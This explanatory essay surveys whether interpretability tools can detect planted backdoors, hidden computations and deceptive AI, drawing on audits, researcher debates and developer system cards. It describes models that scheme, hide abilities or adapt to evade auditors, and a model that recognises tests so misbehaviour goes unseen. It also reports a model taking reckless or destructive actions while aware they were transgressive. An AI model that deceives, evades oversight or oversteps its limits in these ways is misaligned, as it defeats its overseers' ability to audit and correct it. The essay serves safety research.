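Planted computations may differ from those that arise during ordinary training. *AuditBench* suggests that this could matter, because its results depended on how the same behaviours were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. The agent's best tool succeeded on more than 80% of attempts with the document-trained models, but gave only modest gains with the conversation-trained ones. A detection rate from either method could therefore be a poor guide to how often behaviours that nobody planted would be detected.

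Real cases could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Kassem and colleagues describe the changes from narrow fine-tuning as small and localised, whereas a computation that developed over a whole training run might be spread through the network. Taylor and colleagues think that a model trained directly to hide its abilities may be harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident. A model that reasons about its strategy might reveal it in that reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* suggests that a deceptive model would need to keep track of its own goals, the user's goals and the task, which could produce stronger interactions between features than a simple trigger does.

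The language-switching backdoors may be more realistic in that their triggers take over existing language components instead of creating a separate circuit, as earlier work on the same models found. Studies of fine-tuning have also generally found that it adjusts abilities a model already has. Natural hidden computations may work this way too, so a blind test should include planted computations that reuse existing components as well as ones that require new circuits.

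If the auditors failed to detect working backdoors on test inputs that included triggers, a normal-looking remainder could no longer serve as general evidence that nothing was hidden, because the experiment would have produced counterexamples. Some natural hidden computations might still be detectable, and the auditors might succeed with a better replacement. The first team could check whether a better replacement helps by repeating the test with replacements of several sizes.

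A positive result would apply most directly to computations, triggers and models similar to those tested. It would be stronger evidence if the auditors also detected kinds of computation they had not used in developing their methods. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, so even perfect results would not extend to every computation someone could plant.

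## What would persuade skeptics, and what do proponents reply?

Nobody seems to have run the blind test, so people who disagree about completeness have to argue from existing explanations. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the autoencoder study of GPT-4, agree that these explanations do badly on strict tests. Shlegeris has given up on faithful explanations of real models, but Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), thinks the low scores leave plenty of room for measurable progress.

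### Why Redwood stopped

Redwood Research dropped interpretability a few months after its causal scrubbing experiments. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* guesses that Redwood did so because whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In his own account, from early 2024, Shlegeris puts more weight on the experiments. The explanations had scored badly on the measure he still considers by far the most reasonable. He believes nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model. He doesn't expect anyone to, so measuring faithfulness no longer seems very important to him.

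He would rather judge methods by their practical results, for example on weak-to-strong generalisation or measurement tampering detection. The first means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and getting it to outperform the supervisor. The second means noticing when an AI has interfered with the measurements people use to check its work. Good results on either would show that a method was useful, but not that anyone had understood the model.

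One researcher asked Shlegeris whether his pessimism extended to small, unlabelled circuits, which might still help with practical tasks. Another replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations that people can fully understand, and that the prospects for unlabelled circuits depend on the architecture and on how small the circuits have to be. Shlegeris's pessimism therefore applies more clearly to replacements made of written descriptions than to transcoders.

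### Results that would change a skeptic's mind

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt talked with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, about what would count as success. Nanda's best example of a well-explained part was an attention head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's probability. The explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, and a more specific version of it accounted for 30% to 40%. One of the skeptics replied that 30% to 40% was not a complete explanation.

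Nanda suggested that current results might look messy only because of superposition, and that better autoencoders could help. The skeptics agreed that this was coherent, but said it needed its own argument. Someone who blames the tools for poor results can't also cite those results as evidence that the field is succeeding.

They proposed a harder test. Researchers would choose a task that small models can't do, such as difficult multiple-choice questions, and look for a circuit in a large model that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage when everything outside the circuit is resampled. Nanda pointed out that a sufficiently large circuit would always pass, so the question was whether a small one could. He was not very optimistic, and the skeptics expected him to fail. They also agreed that even a small circuit would not be an explanation until someone had worked out what its parts meant.

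Another proposal, which comes closer to testing for hidden computation, is to train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code. A researcher then has to discover this behavior from the model's internals and write an example that triggers it. One participant thought good autoencoders might make this possible, because the researcher could look for surprising connections to a feature for sadness. The skeptics wanted any success compared with the results of simpler methods, including just talking to the model.

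But success on planted behaviour might not settle the matter. One participant pointed out that if researchers build a scheming model using only simple training, the scheming could be much easier to find than the real thing, while if they may use any method, they could design it to defeat the inspectors' tools, including tools that would have caught a real schemer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, calls such models far from perfect but still good enough for useful research.

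### Listing every feature

The most ambitious safety proposal, associated with Chris Olah of Anthropic, is to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. In principle, this would support a claim about every input, including untested ones. Superposition is an obstacle because it means a model's neurons don't provide such a list. Olah (2023) writes in *Interpretability Dreams* that his group's current research focuses on resolving superposition, as a foundation for its longer-term goals.

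*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 account by Evan Hubinger, describes the kind of evidence Olah hoped for. If auditors could reliably find flaws planted by an opposing team, they might also catch problems that arise naturally. The audits described earlier have fallen well short of that. Google DeepMind points out that even in Anthropic's successful audit of a model with a hidden objective, the investigators were helped by a dataset in which a small fraction of documents were obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search.

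A list of features could also be complete in one sense and still miss the variables the model uses. In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty draw the animal using only those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although nothing in those layers uses either concept. With the right fifty numbers, the model could also draw a unicorn, even if its training data had none. An inspector who found no unicorn feature in the list could wrongly conclude that the model couldn't draw one. An inspector could make the same mistake about deception if the list had no feature for it.

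A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. An autoencoder with limited capacity might then keep the fifty numbers for drawing instead of using a thousand features for individual animals. Sam Marks gave some evidence that autoencoders detect more than patterns in the text. When he and his colleagues trained them on a small Pythia model with random weights, the most interesting features responded to particular tokens, and most of the others had no clear meaning. Features from the trained model looked much better, but later studies with random networks showed that automated scores often don't reflect this difference.

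The list may also keep growing, so an inspector would have to know when to stop adding to it. According to Google DeepMind, larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. This suggests that better tools can recover some of what is missing, but also that the error contains real concepts and not just noise.

John Wentworth suggested a way to rule out other influences on an outcome without listing them all, which is to find a small set of variables that almost completely determines it. Everything else in the network can then have little influence on that outcome, whether or not anyone understands how those variables work. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already tries to do this, and that the difficulty is getting enough precision from a small set.

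### Does interpretability have to rule anything out?

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger thinks behavioural tests work for measuring what a model can do, but he has a fundamental concern about using them to judge whether it is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. A model with other goals might behave well until it had a reason not to. He therefore proposes that developers should have to show they understand why their model behaves as it does, with stricter requirements for more capable models.

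He also recognises that this could recreate the original problem. If inspectors judge understanding by an average over a narrow set of inputs, the evaluation may be no better than a behavioural test at detecting rare failures. He thinks using the whole training distribution would help a lot, but not with a trigger that never appears in it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that recent breakthroughs had put interpretability on the right track. He wanted the field to hurry so that its methods would be ready in time, because AI was advancing very quickly. Nanda responded with *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), which rejects an argument he used to believe, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive AI would find it much harder to fake its internal processing than to say what people want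 to hear. Nanda objects that this argument holds behavioural tests to a strict standard while ignoring the errors in interpretability tools. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough, although he says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and an internal test misses 50%. If the two fail independently, together they miss only 10%. But if the internal test misses every model that the behavioural test misses, together they still miss 20%. A mediocre method can therefore be valuable if its errors are independent of other methods' errors, and researchers can check for that independence without knowing how much of the model the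 method explains.

It would take a lot of independent evidence to show that a model is not deceptive. Nanda tentatively defines a highly reliable safeguard as one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Ten tests that each missed half of all deceptive models would reach that level, but only if their failures were independent. They might not be, because an AI that understood the tests could try to evade them all at once.

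One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could discard the rest and deploy a replacement model containing only the part they understood. Developers would then no longer have to show that the discarded part was harmless. If the 99.9% referred to recovered performance, they might lose little by leaving that part out.

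Shlegeris agreed in principle but said that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they address. Another reply was that a good replacement might contain more than people understood, since the exact strengths of features could carry information that nobody had noticed. Discarding the unexplained part of the network would therefore make the replacement safe only if researchers had interpreted everything they kept.

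A commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use AI safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers, pointed out that detecting a deceptive model may not be enough. Developers may also need to convince other people that the model is deceptive, or to keep using it even though they know it is scheming. The commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would persuade people without accompanying bad behaviour.

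### Are the tools immature, or are the models too complicated?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, trace the field's failures to its founding assumption that people can understand a complex AI system by working upwards from its parts. If they are right, better autoencoders won't solve the problem. In a related comment on Nanda's post, someone with experience in neuroscience doubted that neuroscience was held back mainly by limited access to brain activity, which is far harder to record and alter than activity in an artificial network.

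Google DeepMind researchers think models have some clear structure that drives their behaviour in important ways, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. They see no sign that the error in autoencoders will disappear, and are willing to ignore the messy part or try to limit its effects. That is reasonable for many purposes, but the part they ignore could contain a hidden computation.

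Gao's best evidence that the tools are immature is that circuits have become much smaller. The 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. His team's weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't direct, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret. He expects the techniques could be extended to existing models, and suggests building an interpretable version of GPT-1 to learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

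He also argues that the field can measure its progress with strict tests, such as causal scrubbing or replacing a model's activations with values predicted from written descriptions. By his account, every current method scores exactly zero on the strongest possible tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and make them stricter over time. Journals and colleagues may give little credit to a familiar result that passes a harder test, so he wants the field to reward rigour more.

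A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding was possible even with better tools, because an AI absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't be enough, because the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changed the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments could avoid this problem. But some parts of a model compensate when others are removed, and some work against the correct answer, which makes such arguments hard in practice as well as in theory.

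Another commenter thought the agenda might still succeed with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. A rising score on one fixed, strict test would support that view, especially if it rose for ordinary models as well as those trained to be interpretable. Scores that stopped rising despite much larger tools and more labour would support the skeptics.

### Completeness or usefulness

Google DeepMind came to favour practical tests partly because its researchers spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, often trying to improve the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. They now think this taught them little, because nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error implied. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought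 to look for.

Google DeepMind's researchers take their main example of useful partial understanding from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have caused some of the increase, though Google DeepMind's researchers doubt it. The experiment gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a perfect score, but it didn't show what else the tests had missed.

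Gao compares such fixes to changing a program's settings until it works again. Developers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and future AI may differ greatly from current models. A detailed explanation could at least show developers that a method depended on something that had changed. A commenter on the essay adds that optimising against a warning signal makes models more likely to evade it, and that deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

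A 2026 post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, also objects to judging interpretability tools by their effect on a chosen safety task. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a lie detector could score very well on a test by catching only models that openly state an intention to lie, then miss real strategic deception. Its researchers recommend looking for such gaps and changing the task when it stops tracking the real goal. They also say a task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively.

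The two programmes overlap in practice, since Google DeepMind wants some researchers to keep pursuing full reverse engineering and Gao wants regular tests against evidence. But they disagree about which evidence should count. Google DeepMind would judge even the most ambitious work by its results on tasks, whereas Gao treats a more faithful explanation as progress in itself.

This also affects whether they name a threshold. Greenblatt's 99% is a share of a model's performance, while Nanda's 99.9% is the chance that a safeguard works, so an explanation could meet one standard and fail the other. Hubinger's requirement gets stricter as models become more capable, but he doesn't give a number. Gao has no precise definition of full understanding and doesn't think the field needs one yet. Google DeepMind rejects approximation error as the measure of success, and Shlegeris has lost interest in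 faithfulness scores, so neither has much reason to set a threshold.

### What developers claim when they release a model

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes experiments with attribution graphs, sparse-autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The card calls these methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

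Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a longer section on the model's internals, which covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and an investigation of overly aggressive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes an autoencoder trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and the researchers used gradients to estimate which ones influenced the model's behaviour.

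In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A few well-tested features could support this claim, since it is only about whether that awareness was present. Anthropic was not claiming to have explained the whole model or ruled out hidden computation, and an autoencoder on one layer could not justify such a claim.

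*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card for being open about its limits but considers some of its conclusions too confident. One concern is that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions and be weaker evidence than it appears. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic discusses in connection with its pre-release testing, may have a similar weakness because they are built from copies of the model they examine.
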